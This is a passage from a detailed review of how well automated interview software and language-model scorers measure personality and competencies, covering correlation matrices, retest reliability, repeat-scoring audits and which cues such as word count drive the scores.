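| Emotional stability | .10 | .00 | .29 | .28 | .12 |
| Openness | .30 | .14 | .36 | .16 | .34 |

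The convergent correlations on the diagonal, where software and observers assess the same trait, average .42. The other 20 correlations pair different traits and average .24. The difference, .18, is the first discrimination index. It is positive, as it should be, so the scores carry some information about specific traits.

The extraversion score mostly tracks its own trait, correlating .66 with rated extraversion and no more than .30 with any other rated trait. The conscientiousness score, however, correlates .54 with both rated conscientiousness and rated extraversion. An employer who shortlisted on this score would favour people who seemed outgoing as much as people who seemed organised. The openness and emotional stability scores correlate more strongly with rated extraversion than with ratings of their own traits.

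The rest of the matrix shows correlations between traits within each method. The software's extraversion and conscientiousness scores correlated .61, while the observers' ratings of the two traits correlated only .27. The software's scores therefore separated the traits less clearly than the observers' ratings did. One likely reason is that talking more raised both of the software's scores.

Over all pairs of traits, however, the software was no worse than the observers at distinguishing traits. Its scores for different traits correlated .33 on average, and the observers' ratings .34. The second discrimination index, .09, is the convergent correlation of .42 minus the average of these two figures. It is positive if two measures of the same trait agree more than one method's measures of different traits do. The third index, method variance, is how much higher correlations between different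 traits are within a method (about .33) than across methods (.24). This difference, about .10, comes from using the same method to measure both traits, for example from observers' general impressions.

This is one of six matrices, since each of the three sets of models scored two new samples. In all six, the extraversion score correlated more strongly with ratings of extraversion than with ratings of any other trait. The conscientiousness score correlated most strongly with ratings of its own trait in four matrices, agreeableness in three, emotional stability in two and openness in one. The average discrimination indices were positive throughout (.17 for the first and .06 for the second), and Hickman and colleagues reasonably count this as evidence in the models' favour. But applicants receive scores for particular traits, and a positive average doesn't show that the openness score distinguishes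 openness from other traits.

Unreliable ratings explain some of the problem. In the third sample, the observers' averaged ratings had a reliability of .78 for extraversion and .49 for openness, and noise in a rating lowers its correlations with other measures. Dividing each correlation by the square root of the rating's reliability corrects for this. The openness score's correlation with rated openness then rises from .34 to .49, and its correlation with rated extraversion rises from .45 to .51. The gap mostly disappears, but the score still doesn't correlate more strongly with openness than with extraversion.

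### Human interviewers on the same indices

An employer's usual alternative to interview software is a human interviewer, not the ideal test with which critics sometimes compare it. Hickman and colleagues calculated the same indices for a 2005 study by Van Iddekinge, Raymark and Roth, in which people assessed personality through a structured interview.

| Index | Human interviewers, 2005 | Observer-trained models, new samples | Self-report-trained models, same sample |
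|---|---|---|---|
| Average convergent correlation | .32 | .37 | .12 |
| First discrimination index | .12 | .17 | .04 |
| Second discrimination index | −.11 | .06 | −.05 |
| Method variance | .23 | .10 | .09 |

(The .12 differs slightly from the .10 in the earlier table because the published averages differ.)

The second index was negative for human interviewers, which means that different traits measured by one method correlated more strongly than two measures of the same trait. The observer-trained models did better than the interviewers on all four indices. This partly answers the criticism that the software confuses traits, because anyone who rejects it for that reason should have similar doubts about interviewers' personality ratings.

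The comparison is imperfect. The 2005 interviewers assessed facets, which are narrower components of the Big Five traits and may be harder to tell apart. The models trained on human ratings also had an advantage because they were tested against the same kind of rating. Models trained on self-reports showed much weaker convergence than the human interviewers, so the result supports training on human ratings rather than automated scoring in general.

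### Consistency across occasions and across models

When the 99 students repeated their interview two weeks later, the observer-trained models' two sets of scores correlated .50 on average. Extraversion was the most consistent at .70, followed by conscientiousness at .65, openness at .52, agreeableness at .43 and emotional stability at only .23. Self-report-trained models averaged .46. These correlations are higher than those for human interviews a year apart, as one would expect with a shorter gap, but well below those for questionnaires.

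Some of the inconsistency came from counting individual words. People who describe a different project the second time use different nouns, even if they talk in much the same way. An earlier version of the study used only broad word categories, and its observer-trained models had average retest correlations between .56 and .63. Koutsoumpis and colleagues retested over seven months and found that scores were somewhat stable but less reliable than is normally required for personnel selection.

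Hickman and colleagues also ran a stricter check. They scored the first interview with a model trained on one sample and the second interview with a model trained on another, then correlated the results. This correlation, called the generalized coefficient of equivalence and stability, measures how similarly two independently built scorers for the same trait rank people on different days.

Scores from observer-trained models built on different samples correlated at .66 for extraversion, .53 for conscientiousness, .31 for openness, .19 for agreeableness and .05 for emotional stability. An extraversion score therefore means roughly the same thing whichever sample the developer used, but two vendors who followed identical procedures with different training groups could rank the same applicants on emotional stability in almost unrelated orders.

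Models trained on self-reports can be reliable without being valid. The agreeableness model from the second sample had a retest correlation of .85, among the highest in the study, but its scores correlated only .06 and .21 with those of the agreeableness models from the other two samples. It measured something stable about the students, but there is little reason to think that this was agreeableness.

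### An off-the-shelf tool that reversed a trait

Some of the same researchers had earlier tested Watson Personality Insights, a commercial IBM product that was not designed for interviews. IBM had trained it on the tweets and self-reports of Twitter users, and reported an average correlation of .33 between its scores and self-reports when it was used on social media text. Hickman, Tay and Woo (2019), in *Validity Evidence for Off-the-Shelf Language-Based Personality Assessment Using Video Interviews*, ran it on 166 transcripts of people talking for about three minutes on a topic of their choice.

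The tool's scores correlated .18 with self-reports for openness, .17 for agreeableness, and close to zero for extraversion and conscientiousness. For neuroticism, the opposite of emotional stability, they correlated −.20 with self-reports and −.41 with observer ratings, so people whom observers found more anxious tended to get lower neuroticism scores. The tool's conscientiousness and neuroticism scores correlated .70 with each other, whereas participants' self-reports of the two traits correlated −.51.

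An employer could not have detected this from IBM's published accuracy figures, which may well have been correct for tweets. The test is now old and covers one product and one open-ended prompt. Its participants also overlap with the first sample of the larger study, so the two aren't independent. But it is a clear case of a model that worked in one setting giving misleading scores in another, and it explains why researchers have since mostly trained on interviews.

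### From mock interviews to real applicants

Job applicants have a strong reason to exaggerate that volunteers in a mock interview mostly lack. In *Validity evidence for personality scores from algorithms trained on low-stakes verbal data*, Stevenor, Hickman and colleagues (2024) trained models on transcripts and interviewer ratings from low-stakes interviews, then applied them to 107 high-stakes ones. The models represented what people said using RoBERTa and a record of which words each person used.

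This study is especially informative because it had ratings from references as well as from interviewers and the applicants themselves. References have seen the applicant outside the interview, so their ratings come closer to reputation in Hogan and Blickle's sense. The automated scores matched the interviewers' ratings more closely than they matched those of the applicants or references. They also resembled the interviewers' ratings in how they related to applicants' interview behaviour, biographical details and hireability.

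The models transferred to real hiring in that they continued to reproduce interviewers' ratings. Their weaker match with references suggests that much of what they reproduced was specific to the interview.

Every score except emotional stability also had a large correlation with the number of words the applicant spoke, even though RoBERTa is supposed to capture meaning. Discriminant evidence was weak for the scores, and equally weak for the interviewers, the references and the applicants' own questionnaires, so none of the available measures separates the traits cleanly, at least among job applicants. The scores improved a little on this test with LASSO, a method related to elastic net that drops more cues.

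A second part of the study compared scores with supervisors' later ratings of job performance for 25 people and found weak to moderate correlations, none statistically significant. With so few people, a correlation has to reach about .40 to be significant, so this result is weak evidence for or against a link between scores and job performance.

### Fifteen-second clips and "apparent" personality

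Computer scientists have mostly worked with a different kind of data, such as the ChaLearn First Impressions dataset, released for a competition in 2016. It contains 10,000 clips of about 15 seconds each from YouTube videos of people talking to a camera. The clips are labeled for apparent personality, the field's term for the impression a person makes on strangers.

*Explaining First Impressions* (*Explaining First Impressions* (2018)) describes the labelling.

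 About 2,500 online workers compared clips in pairs and chose, for example, which person seemed friendlier, with "friendly" standing in for extraversion. The researchers then turned 321,684 comparisons into scores with the Bradley–Terry–Luce model. It gives each clip a number θ such that

P(clip i beats clip j) = e^θᵢ / (e^θᵢ + e^θⱼ)

and picks the numbers that best fit the workers' choices. Two clips with equal θ should each win half the time. If one is ahead by 1, it should win about 73% of the time. The method spares workers from having to use a rating scale consistently, but it can't add information that isn't in their first impressions.

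The workers also chose whom they would invite to a job interview. The five trait labels together explained 91% of the variance in the interview label, even though the workers based both on a few seconds of a YouTube video. Labels like these are close to a measure of how good an impression someone makes.

Models predict human ratings quite well. In a table compiled by Hickman and colleagues, a 2016 competition result explained 54% of the variance in apparent conscientiousness, compared with about 18% in their own interviews (a correlation of .42, squared). Some of the difference may come from a flaw in how the competition's organisers divided the data. *Background Hardly Matters* (2019) found that 83% of the test clips came from videos that had also supplied training clips. A model could therefore do well partly by recognising people or rooms from the training clips.

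One person can also have different "ground truth" trait values in different clips, as *On the Effect of Observed Subject Biases in Apparent Personality Analysis* (2019) points out. An impression can change from one moment to the next, but a trait shouldn't change between two parts of the same video.

Researchers have generally been open about the distinction between real and apparent personality. *First Impressions* (2018), a survey, called the relationship between the two almost unexplored in computer vision. *An Open-source Benchmark of Deep Learning Models* (2022) cautioned that behaviour in short clips may not reliably represent long-term traits, and *Enhancing Apparent Personality Trait Analysis with Cross-Modal Embeddings* (2024) describes predicting viewers' perceptions as a different task from evaluating real traits. *Perception or Prejudice* (2026) still draws 1,104 test videos from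 the dataset to examine how models that process video and text reason about personality. If a vendor cites high accuracy on these clips, that is evidence of how well its model predicts viewers' first impressions of people on YouTube.

### Better labels in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has focused on improving the human ratings. Zhang and colleagues gave their 12 personality raters nine hours of training, compared with one or two hours for Hickman and colleagues' raters, and had at least three of them rate each person. For questions aimed at specific traits, the raters' absolute agreement (where 1 is perfect) was .82 for extraversion, .75 for conscientiousness, .69 for agreeableness and .65 for honesty-humility.

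The observer ratings also agreed more closely with self-reports, with correlations of .42 for extraversion, .41 for conscientiousness, .25 for agreeableness and .22 for honesty-humility. The correlation for conscientiousness is far above the earlier .09, so recorded interviews do not inevitably produce near-zero agreement on that trait.

The wording of the questions may account for some of the improvement. The question about disorganised workspaces also asked people how typical this was of them. Someone who replies that it hardly ever happens has more or less answered a questionnaire item aloud, and the raters heard the answer. This is a sensible way to get relevant material, but it has the main weakness of questionnaires, which is that applicants can say whatever sounds best. Zhang and colleagues' participants were paid volunteers applying for a fictitious job, so their results don't show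 how strong the agreement would be among people applying for a real one.

The competency labels were less reliable. Recruiters rated integrity, collegiality, social versatility and development orientation, with absolute agreement ranging from .32 to .46. In a statistical analysis, these four ratings and the overall performance rating all reflected a single component, and the four competencies together explained 87% of the variance in overall performance. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the ratings capture what recruiters value. It also means that the recruiters hardly distinguished integrity from collegiality, so a model trained on their labels has little chance of learning the difference.

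Zhang and colleagues then trained a range of models on the personality ratings and tested them on 130 people. They report mean squared error, the average squared difference between predicted and actual ratings, which is hard to interpret without knowing how much the ratings varied. Two quite different video models had identical errors on all four traits, averaging .214, probably because both gave everyone roughly the average rating. If so, .214 is the baseline error for a model that cannot distinguish between individuals. The best model, which combined text, sound and video, had an error of .123, a little over 40% lower. That would correspond to a correlation of about .65 with the raters, clearly better than the older models' .41, but this estimate depends on the guess about the baseline.

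A smaller study using a simpler method found weaker agreement. Cronje's master's dissertation, *Examining Personality Assessment in Asynchronous Video Interviews (AVIs)* (2025), compared scores from a program that counted trait-related keywords with those from 15 trained raters for 161 mock interviews. The overall correlation was .29. This figure pools all six HEXACO traits, so it could partly reflect both methods scoring some traits higher than others, which wouldn't help distinguish applicants.

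There is some disagreement about whether models work on new questions. Shan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Protocol Personality Assessment with LLMs*, state that what a model learns from one set of questions does not transfer to another, while Hickman and colleagues found that average agreement fell only from .41 to .37. The choice of statistic may explain part of this difference. A correlation depends only on how people compare with one another, so if new questions make everybody sound more outgoing, it can stay the same while mean squared error gets worse. That shift would matter little to an employer who ranks applicants, but it would affect who gets rejected under a fixed cutoff score.

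Shan and colleagues reuse ratings from an earlier study as examples. For each new interviewee, their system finds people in that study who behaved similarly and selects some whose personality ratings vary. It shows these examples to three language models and averages their scores. In tests between two datasets of 644 and 677 people, this cut mean squared error by 44% in one direction and 17% in the other, compared with the best method that used no examples. Human ratings supply both the examples and the standard for measuring error, so the gain is again in agreement with observers.

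## Agreement and repeat-scoring studies: language models that read transcripts

A language-model scorer might measure personality better than a trained scoring model. It usually receives only words, so a pleasant voice or a good camera can't affect the score directly. It also hasn't been fitted to a particular group of interviewers' ratings, so it hasn't learned their preference for fluent speakers.

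But a transcript still shows how long and well organised an answer is, and how wide the applicant's vocabulary is. Language models learned from human writing, much of it by people who admire these qualities. A "teamwork" score could therefore mostly measure how good the answer is as writing.

### A neutral question as a control

The preprint *The Construct Validity of Automated Written Interview Competency Assessments* tests this fairly directly. In it, 117 people typed answers to a neutral question and 12 questions designed to assess collaboration, communication, leadership and critical thinking. A language model scored the answers on an 11-point scale.

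The competency scores correlated substantially with one another, which may be because good leaders also tend to be good communicators. But they also correlated with the score on the neutral question, which is harder to explain by leadership or collaboration. Something about each person seems to have raised or lowered all their scores together. Writing skill is the most obvious explanation, but effort, answer length and verbal ability would have the same effect, and this design can't separate them.

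The researchers then removed the neutral-question score from the competency scores. The partial correlation shows how this works. For two competency scores A and B and a neutral score N, it is

r(AB without N) = (r_AB − r_AN · r_BN) / √((1 − r_AN²)(1 − r_BN²))

If collaboration and leadership correlated .70 with each other and each correlated .60 with the neutral score (invented figures), their partial correlation, controlling for the neutral score, would be .34/.64, or .53.

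Factor analysis, which looks for groups of scores that rise and fall together, found three factors in the adjusted scores. One combined communication and leadership, and the other two were collaboration and critical thinking. People who scored high on the critical thinking factor tended to do better at verbal reasoning. Collaboration was linked mostly to conscientiousness, and the shared factor for communication and leadership to open-mindedness. The preprint concludes that the scores have construct validity beyond a general response tendency.

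This is probably right, because if the scores had reflected only writing quality, collaboration and critical thinking would be unlikely to relate to different outside measures. But one neutral question is a noisy measure of writing skill, so controlling for it leaves some of the general factor behind. Suppose two competency scores reflect only writing skill and correlate .80 with it, while the neutral score correlates .60 with it. The competency scores will correlate .64 with each other, and controlling for the neutral score lowers this only to .53, even though neither score measures a competency.

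The factors also separate partly because varimax rotation keeps them uncorrelated by design. Some of the correlations with outside measures are a little odd. Critical thinking should correlate with verbal reasoning, but collaboration would more naturally correlate with agreeableness than with conscientiousness.

An employer who buys such a product normally sees the raw scores, with the general factor still in them. Someone who writes well would tend to look like a better collaborator, leader and critical thinker. This may be legitimate for the communication score, at least if the job involves writing. Human recruiters have much the same problem, since the competency ratings that Zhang and colleagues collected from them also reflected a single component. Vendors could easily add a neutral question as a check and report how strongly each competency score correlates with it.

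### Trait scores against self-reports

Most tests of trait scoring compare a language model's scores with self-reports. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025) used transcripts of real interviews, though not job interviews, in which 518 American adults talked about difficult or transitional events in their lives, such as stress at work or illness. Each person filled in a ten-item Big Five questionnaire in the same session. Three models (GPT-4.1 Mini, a Llama 3.3 model and a DeepSeek model) read the transcripts and scored each trait from 1 to 5.

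The highest correlation for any trait was .25, for GPT-4.1 Mini on conscientiousness. No model's correlation exceeded .15 on any other trait. On the item "is outgoing, sociable", all three models' scores correlated negatively with people's own answers.

In *Can LLMs Assess Personality?*, Matšenas, Lello and colleagues (2026) got much higher correlations by letting the model ask the questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash held 20 short conversations with each of 33 people, four for each Big Five trait, and could follow up until it had enough information or the person had sent ten messages. A separate scoring model then read each person's 20 transcripts together. Participants filled in a 50-item questionnaire afterwards.

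The table compares both studies with the agreement between human observers and self-reports in two of the video interview studies. The samples and questionnaires differ, so only large gaps in agreement mean much.

| Trait | Observers (Hickman and colleagues) | Observers (Zhang and colleagues) | Language models, life-event interviews (Zhu and colleagues) | Language model, guided conversations (Matšenas and colleagues) |
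|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | .33 | .42 | .15 or lower | .58 |
| Agreeableness | .30 | .25 | .15 or lower | .38 |
| Conscientiousness | .09 | .41 | .25 at best | .42 |
| Emotional stability | .20 | not rated | .15 or lower | .44 |
| Openness | .15 | not rated | .15 or lower | .46 |

On conscientiousness, the models that read life-event interviews fell within the range of human strangers. They did much worse on extraversion, the trait that strangers judge best. An interview about an illness or a bad year at work may give people few chances to show how sociable they are. That seems a more likely explanation than the missing voice and face, because extraversion was the best-judged trait in the guided conversations, which were also scored from text.

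The guided conversations gave the language models plenty of relevant material. One extraversion question asked whether the person would rather spend time alone or call a friend after a long, exhausting day. This is close to a questionnaire item, like Zhang and colleagues' question about disorganised workspaces, so the answers should agree with a questionnaire, and these 33 people had no job at stake.

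The sample is so small that the estimates are also very imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals of about .04 to .64 for agreeableness and .30 to .77 for extraversion. Matšenas and colleagues describe the two methods as statistically equivalent for conscientiousness, openness and neuroticism because average scores did not differ significantly. That isn't a test of equivalence, and two methods can produce the same average while ranking people quite differently. In a cluster analysis, the conversational conscientiousness scores grouped with extraversion instead of with the questionnaire's conscientiousness scores. Hickman and colleagues' trained models also mixed up these two traits, so scoring without voice data or fitted weights doesn't necessarily fix the problem.

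Matšenas and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Peters and Matz in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 inferred traits from Facebook posts, with correlations of .29 to .33 with self-reports. Later results don't show a steady improvement on these as models got better, and the kind of text seems to matter at least as much as the model.

The amount of text also matters. Zhu, Jin and Coifman gave GPT-4o Mini transcripts cut to different lengths. With 100 tokens, or about 75 words, most correlations were below .06. With 1,000 tokens, correlations reached .22 for agreeableness and .21 for conscientiousness, and the full transcript did no better. A ninety-second interview answer has perhaps 200 to 250 words, much closer to the 100-token transcript than to the 1,000-token one. If an employer scores each trait from a single short answer, that answer may not contain enough information.

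The models also placed more people in the "high" range for agreeableness and conscientiousness than self-ratings did, up to nearly 400 compared with about 100. These scores would give an employer little help in choosing among the top scorers.

Asking the models to reason step by step, from linguistic cues to a trait score, did not improve the correlations. Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models*, also found little benefit. They tried regression on numerical representations of the text as well, but every correlation with self-reports stayed below .26. Regression did no better than prompting, so the prompts are probably not the main reason the correlations are low. The questionnaire has only two items per trait, which makes it a noisy measure and lowers the correlations, but not by much. Even if its reliability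 were only .50, correcting for that would raise a correlation of .25 to just .35.

Evidence from other kinds of text is more favourable. *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring* (2026) found that scores from seven models converged with self-reports when people wrote or spoke freely about their thoughts and daily lives. "Zero-shot" means the prompt contains no scored examples. In *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Chawota, Speer and colleagues (2026) found some validity for every method they tried. Zero-shot scores did worst, and fine-tuned models, which had further training on people's self-reports, did best. Agreement was higher when answers contained more trait-relevant information, which fits Funder's Realistic Accuracy Model.

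### What human-rated examples add

In few-shot prompting, the prompt includes a few answers that humans have already scored. This is much cheaper than training a model, but the resulting scores are no longer independent of human raters.

*Automated Multiple Mini Interview (MMI) Scoring* (2026) used language models to score multiple mini-interviews, a series of short interviews that many medical schools use for admissions. It measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, and penalises a disagreement by the square of its size. Prompts with three scored examples averaged .62, compared with .32 for fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning usually needs a lot of data (a standard set of scored essays has about 15,000), and schools that write new interview questions every year will never have that much for each question.

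Couvillion (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Predictive Model and Large Language Model Approaches*, compared four prompting strategies and likewise found that language models scored workplace competencies better than trained predictive models. Chawota and colleagues found the reverse for traits. The choice of label may explain the difference. A general-purpose model's training data includes a great deal about what employers consider good communication, but much less about how a particular person will fill in a questionnaire about themselves.

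Shan and colleagues tested their cross-protocol system with and without rated examples in the prompt. Without examples, three small open models averaged together had a mean squared error of .405 against observer ratings on four traits, while GPT-5, a much stronger model, had .646. On the second dataset, the small models had an error of .199 and GPT-5 had .252. Adding examples reduced the small models' error to .228 on the first dataset and .165 on the second.

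GPT-5's squared error does not necessarily mean that it judges personality poorly, because squared error combines scoring everyone too high or too low with misjudging individuals. A scorer that rates everyone 0.6 points too low has an error of at least .36 even if it ranks them perfectly. GPT-5 did about as well as the small models on extraversion in the first dataset, and its largest errors were on honesty-humility and conscientiousness. Those errors could come from a stricter standard for those traits, from misjudging individuals, or both.

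The first dataset also appears to be the one that Zhang and colleagues collected, where giving everyone the average rating would probably produce an error of about .21. If so, even the full system, with an error of .228, did no better by this measure than ignoring the interviews and giving everyone the average. The comparison is a little unfair, because Shan and colleagues deliberately withheld the average rating from their system. Still, much of the 44% improvement could have come from learning how high human raters usually score people, rather than from getting better at distinguishing more conscientious people from less conscientious ones. Correlations with the human ratings would show whether it did, but the main results are squared errors.

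The models drew some information from the interviewee's own answers rather than simply copying the examples. When Shan and colleagues used the average of the ratings attached to the same five examples as the prediction, the error rose from .228 to .291 on the first dataset and from .165 to .379 on the second. But the three models did not always agree with each other. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, they ranged from .27 to .83 across the constructs in the two datasets.

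### Effects of the prompt

*Personality Auto-Scoring with Large Language Models Using a Realistic Accuracy Model* tested prompts built around Funder's model, a theory of judgement, on text interviews conducted by a chatbot. These prompts beat plain zero-shot prompts in job-focused interviews with 218 people, but their advantage was smaller in narrative interviews with 303 people.

Telling the model to act as an expert seems less useful. In *How Model Size, Temperature, and Prompt Style Affect LLM-Human Assessment Score Alignment* (2025), a study of educational assessment, this raised the scores and made them agree less with those of human experts. The smaller model, GPT-4o mini, agreed very poorly with the human raters, while a larger model agreed with the raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other. The study warns that agreement among several language models is no substitute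 for comparing their scores with people's.

Rubin and Grissom (2026), in *Leveraging Large Language Models*, also found that stronger models and more detailed prompts gave steadier scores, which aligned strongly with those of trained human scorers. They tested six models and three prompting methods on short written answers from aspiring school principals, who were being assessed on how well they could hire teachers. These answers draw on professional knowledge, which gives the scorer something definite to look for and makes a rubric easier to write than one for agreeableness.

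### Scoring the same answer twice

Unlike a trained scoring model, a language model may score the same answer differently each time, because it usually generates its output with some randomness. Repeat-scoring studies measure this variation by submitting the same text several times. They don't test whether an applicant would get similar scores in a second interview, so their coefficients are not comparable with the .50 that Hickman and colleagues found for students interviewed two weeks apart.

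The usual statistic is the intraclass correlation, or ICC. In simplified form it is

ICC = variance between answers / (variance between answers + variance between repeats of the same answer)

Several studies report high values. Zhu, Jin and Coifman ran GPT-4o Mini three times on their transcripts and found ICCs from .81 for agreeableness to 1.00 for conscientiousness. *Generative AI Scoring of Constructed Responses* (2026) reports values above .90 for written answers about motivation and leadership from 243 people. Even an ICC of 1.00 does little to show that the scores measure conscientiousness, since the highest correlation between any model's conscientiousness scores and people's own was .25.

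*Scale Collapse, Model Disagreement, and False Precision* (2026) reports much worse results. The audit used ten common interview questions, each with its recommended answer, from a popular collection of preparation material on GitHub. Nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google rated the answers from "no hire" to "strong hire", as if interviewing software engineers at Google, Meta or Amazon. (The paper gives nine models in most places and eleven in others.) Each model rated an answer 10 to 50 times under the same conditions, for 4,600 ratings in all. The ICCs ranged from .16 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to .85 for GPT-5.4-pro.

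The audit also found that the models used very little of the scale. "Leaning hire" made up 77% of the ratings, "leaning no hire" 14%, "hire" 8% and "strong hire" less than half a percent. "No hire" never appeared. The audit summarises this with entropy, H = −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of ratings in each category. H is 0.71 and e^0.71 ≈ 2.03, so the ratings are about as varied as if the models had used two categories equally often.

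In practice, a scale like that would be nearly useless for ranking applicants. But all ten answers came from a list of recommended ones, so they were probably of similar quality, and none was meant to be terrible. A sensible human interviewer might also have put most of them in one or two categories. To show that the scale has collapsed, the audit would have needed bad and outstanding answers too. The audit also counts identical ratings as a symptom of collapse. The model gave the same rating every time in 62% of combinations of question, company, seniority and model, but a perfectly repeatable scorer would also give the same rating every time.

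The narrow range also lowers the ICCs. Suppose a scorer's repeat ratings of the same answer have a variance of 0.04. Its ICC is .90 if the variance between answers is 0.36, but only .20 if the answers are nearly alike and that variance is 0.01. This seems to have happened with GPT-5.4-mini, whose average scores barely differed between questions (a standard deviation of 0.075 on the main set of ratings) and whose ICC was only .34. Its low ICC may be due less to erratic scoring than to rating almost everything "leaning hire".

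Some of the inconsistency is real. The least consistent models, Gemini Flash and Claude Haiku, had standard deviations of 0.37 to 0.42 between repeats, even though the researchers had set randomness to zero or as low as possible. The audit calls this nearly a full grade of jitter, which overstates it, since four ratings of "leaning hire" and a fifth one grade lower would give a standard deviation of 0.4. Still, a one-in-five chance of a different result is large for an applicant near the cutoff.

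These models look even worse on the audit's other measure, the share of cases where all repeats agreed, which was 10–20%. But that share falls as the number of repeats rises, and the audit used 50 repeats for cheaper models and 10 for flagship models. A model that gives its usual rating 95% of the time will produce ten identical ratings about 60% of the time and fifty identical ratings about 8%.

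Averaging ratings reduces this kind of noise. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of k ratings as kr/(1 + (k − 1)r), where r is the reliability of one rating. For Claude Haiku, with r at .16, averaging 16 ratings would raise reliability to about .75. An employer could afford that many ratings for most jobs. Averaging does not correct errors the model makes consistently.

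### Changing the question and changing the model

The audit's data don't support its claim that identical answers receive ratings two grades apart depending on the question. Each question had its own answer, so the low ratings on "Tell me about yourself" could reflect harsh scoring by the models or a weak recommended answer. To tell which, the study would have needed several answers of known quality to each question.

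The audit measured how similarly two models ranked ten pairs of questions and answers, so it also does not directly show that changing models reshuffles the ranking of candidates. Some versions from the same company had a rank correlation of only .25, while some models from different companies reached .87. With ten pairs, a correlation of .25 is compatible with values from roughly −.45 to .76, and .87 with values from roughly .53 to .97. It is therefore too early to say that models from the same company disagree more than models from different companies.

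The audit is more convincing when it compares two models on the same answer, because those comparisons don't have this problem. On the questions about conflict and tough feedback, GPT-5.4-pro rated the answers "leaning no hire" every time, while GPT-5.4-mini rated the same answers "leaning hire" every time. Flagship models averaged 2.67 on the five-point scale and lightweight models averaged 2.98. The audit had no human ratings, so either group could be closer to a good interviewer's ratings.

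The prompt probably contributed to the gap. It included the company's name, the level of the job and the five grades, but it did not define any competencies or describe what a "hire" answer looks like, so each model had to use its own standard. Rubin and Grissom's results suggest that a detailed rubric might narrow the gap.

An employer who rejects everyone below "leaning hire" could pass one applicant and later reject another with an equally good answer because the vendor had switched models in between. Rescoring a stored set of human-rated answers with the new model before each switch would catch this. For similar reasons, *How Model Size, Temperature, and Prompt Style Affect LLM-Human Assessment Score Alignment* advises against having a language model score some students while humans score the rest.

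## Feature inspection and alteration tests: which signals move a score

A score can agree with human ratings and be repeatable whether it depends on what applicants say or on how long they take to say it. Researchers can find out which signals matter by inspecting the weight the model gives each cue, or by changing one thing about an answer and scoring it again. Inspection requires access to the model and works best with simple formulas such as elastic net regression. Alteration tests require only the ability to submit answers, so journalists have been able to run them on commercial products.

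### Cue weights in fifteen models

Hickman and colleagues inspected the fifteen models they had trained on observer ratings, one for each trait in each sample. They first standardised every cue, because cues such as loudness and word counts come in different units. Each weight is therefore the change in score when its cue rises by one standard deviation. The researchers then added up the weights on verbal, vocal and visual cues separately and divided each sum by the total. The percentages below are averages over the three samples.

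| Trait | Verbal cues | Vocal and visual cues | Cues common to all three models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 34% | 38% vocal, 28% visual | More words, louder voice, faster speech, more variable smiling |
| Conscientiousness | 54% | 36% vocal, 9% visual | More words, more long words, fewer words of assent such as "yes" and "OK" |
| Agreeableness | 87% | 13% together | "Love", phrases containing "help", a less hoarse voice |
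| Emotional stability | 80% | 20% together | Less tendency for the lips to stretch and part together |
| Openness | 87% | 13% together | Phrases containing "love" and "one" |

The extraversion cues, such as talking a lot, loudly and fast, with a lively face, are close to what people ordinarily mean by outgoing. But loudness also depends on how far the applicant sits from the microphone. The smile cue measures how much the mouth movement varies, so an applicant who smiles steadily gets less credit on it than one whose smile comes and goes.

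The conscientiousness cues are harder to defend. An organised person may prepare more and so have more to say, but long words probably reflect education and reading at least as much. Words like "OK" may lower the score simply because they are informal. None of the three common cues is about planning, deadlines or checking one's work.

Only some of the cues for the other traits look sensible. "Help people" and "able to help" are reasonable things for an agreeable person to say. A word stem covering "creative" and "creativity" had the largest weight in one openness model and the second largest in another. But a hoarse voice may just mean the applicant has a cold, and it is hard to see why the word "one" should indicate openness. Hickman and colleagues judged the common cues conceptually relevant overall, which seems fair for "help" and "creative" but too generous for several of the others.

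### What a weight can and cannot show

A group of cues can have a larger share of a model's weights than of the variance in its scores. Suppose a model gives a weight of 0.3 to loudness and 0.1 to each of six words, and the seven cues are uncorrelated. The words have 0.6/0.9, or 67%, of the weight, but variance depends on squared weights, so they account for only 0.06/0.15, or 40%, of the variance in scores. Interview models use hundreds of word counts and far fewer vocal measures, so the high verbal percentages may overstate how much the words matter.

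The shares also vary between samples. In the extraversion models, verbal cues had 17.5% of the weight in the first sample and 60% in the third. Yet extraversion scores from models built on different samples agreed better than those for any other trait, probably because people who talk a lot also tend to talk loudly and quickly, so a model can get much the same score from different mixtures of cues. Inspecting only one model would therefore not show whether extraversion scores generally depend more on words or on voice and face.

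A large weight also doesn't establish whether a cue is relevant to the trait. Hickman and colleagues fitted these weights to observers' ratings, so the weights describe how observers use cues, which the lens model calls cue utilisation. If observers take long words as a sign of conscientiousness, long words will get a large weight whether or not the observers are right.

A more informative kind of inspection leaves out a whole group of cues and checks whether predictions get worse. In *Are Automated Video Interviews Smart Enough?*, Hickman, Tay and Woo (2025) trained models on mock video interviews to predict general mental ability, verbal ability, and how intelligent the interviewees seemed to strangers. Verbal cues predicted best, and adding vocal and visual cues did not improve the predictions. The researchers concluded that only verbal cues should contribute to scores for cognitive ability.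 This is good advice even if voices and faces carry a little information, because cues that don't improve accuracy can still introduce bias.

Scoring words alone still did not solve the discriminant problem. Scores trained on observers' ratings of intellect related better to other measures and to outcomes than the ratings themselves did, but there was limited evidence that the scores measured intellect in particular. Both results can occur when a model removes the raters' random errors but keeps their shared liking for fluent speakers, as in the earlier worked example.

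### Answer length

Word count was a positive cue in every extraversion model and every conscientiousness model. In the high-stakes interviews that Stevenor and colleagues scored, every trait score except emotional stability rose strongly with word count. So if these scores carry information about personality, answer length should too.

The evidence for this is weak. *How asynchronous video interview design features influence interviewees' experience* (Orji, 2025) reports data on 114 people who answered three questions in a mock recorded interview and completed a personality questionnaire. Word count correlated −.01 with self-rated extraversion and .08 with self-rated conscientiousness. In a sample this small, the true correlations could be as high as about .17 and .26, and self-ratings are imperfect. But there is no sign of the strong relationship that would justify making word count a main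 input to either score. Word count's clearest correlation, .32, was with how much people said they had promoted their real strengths.

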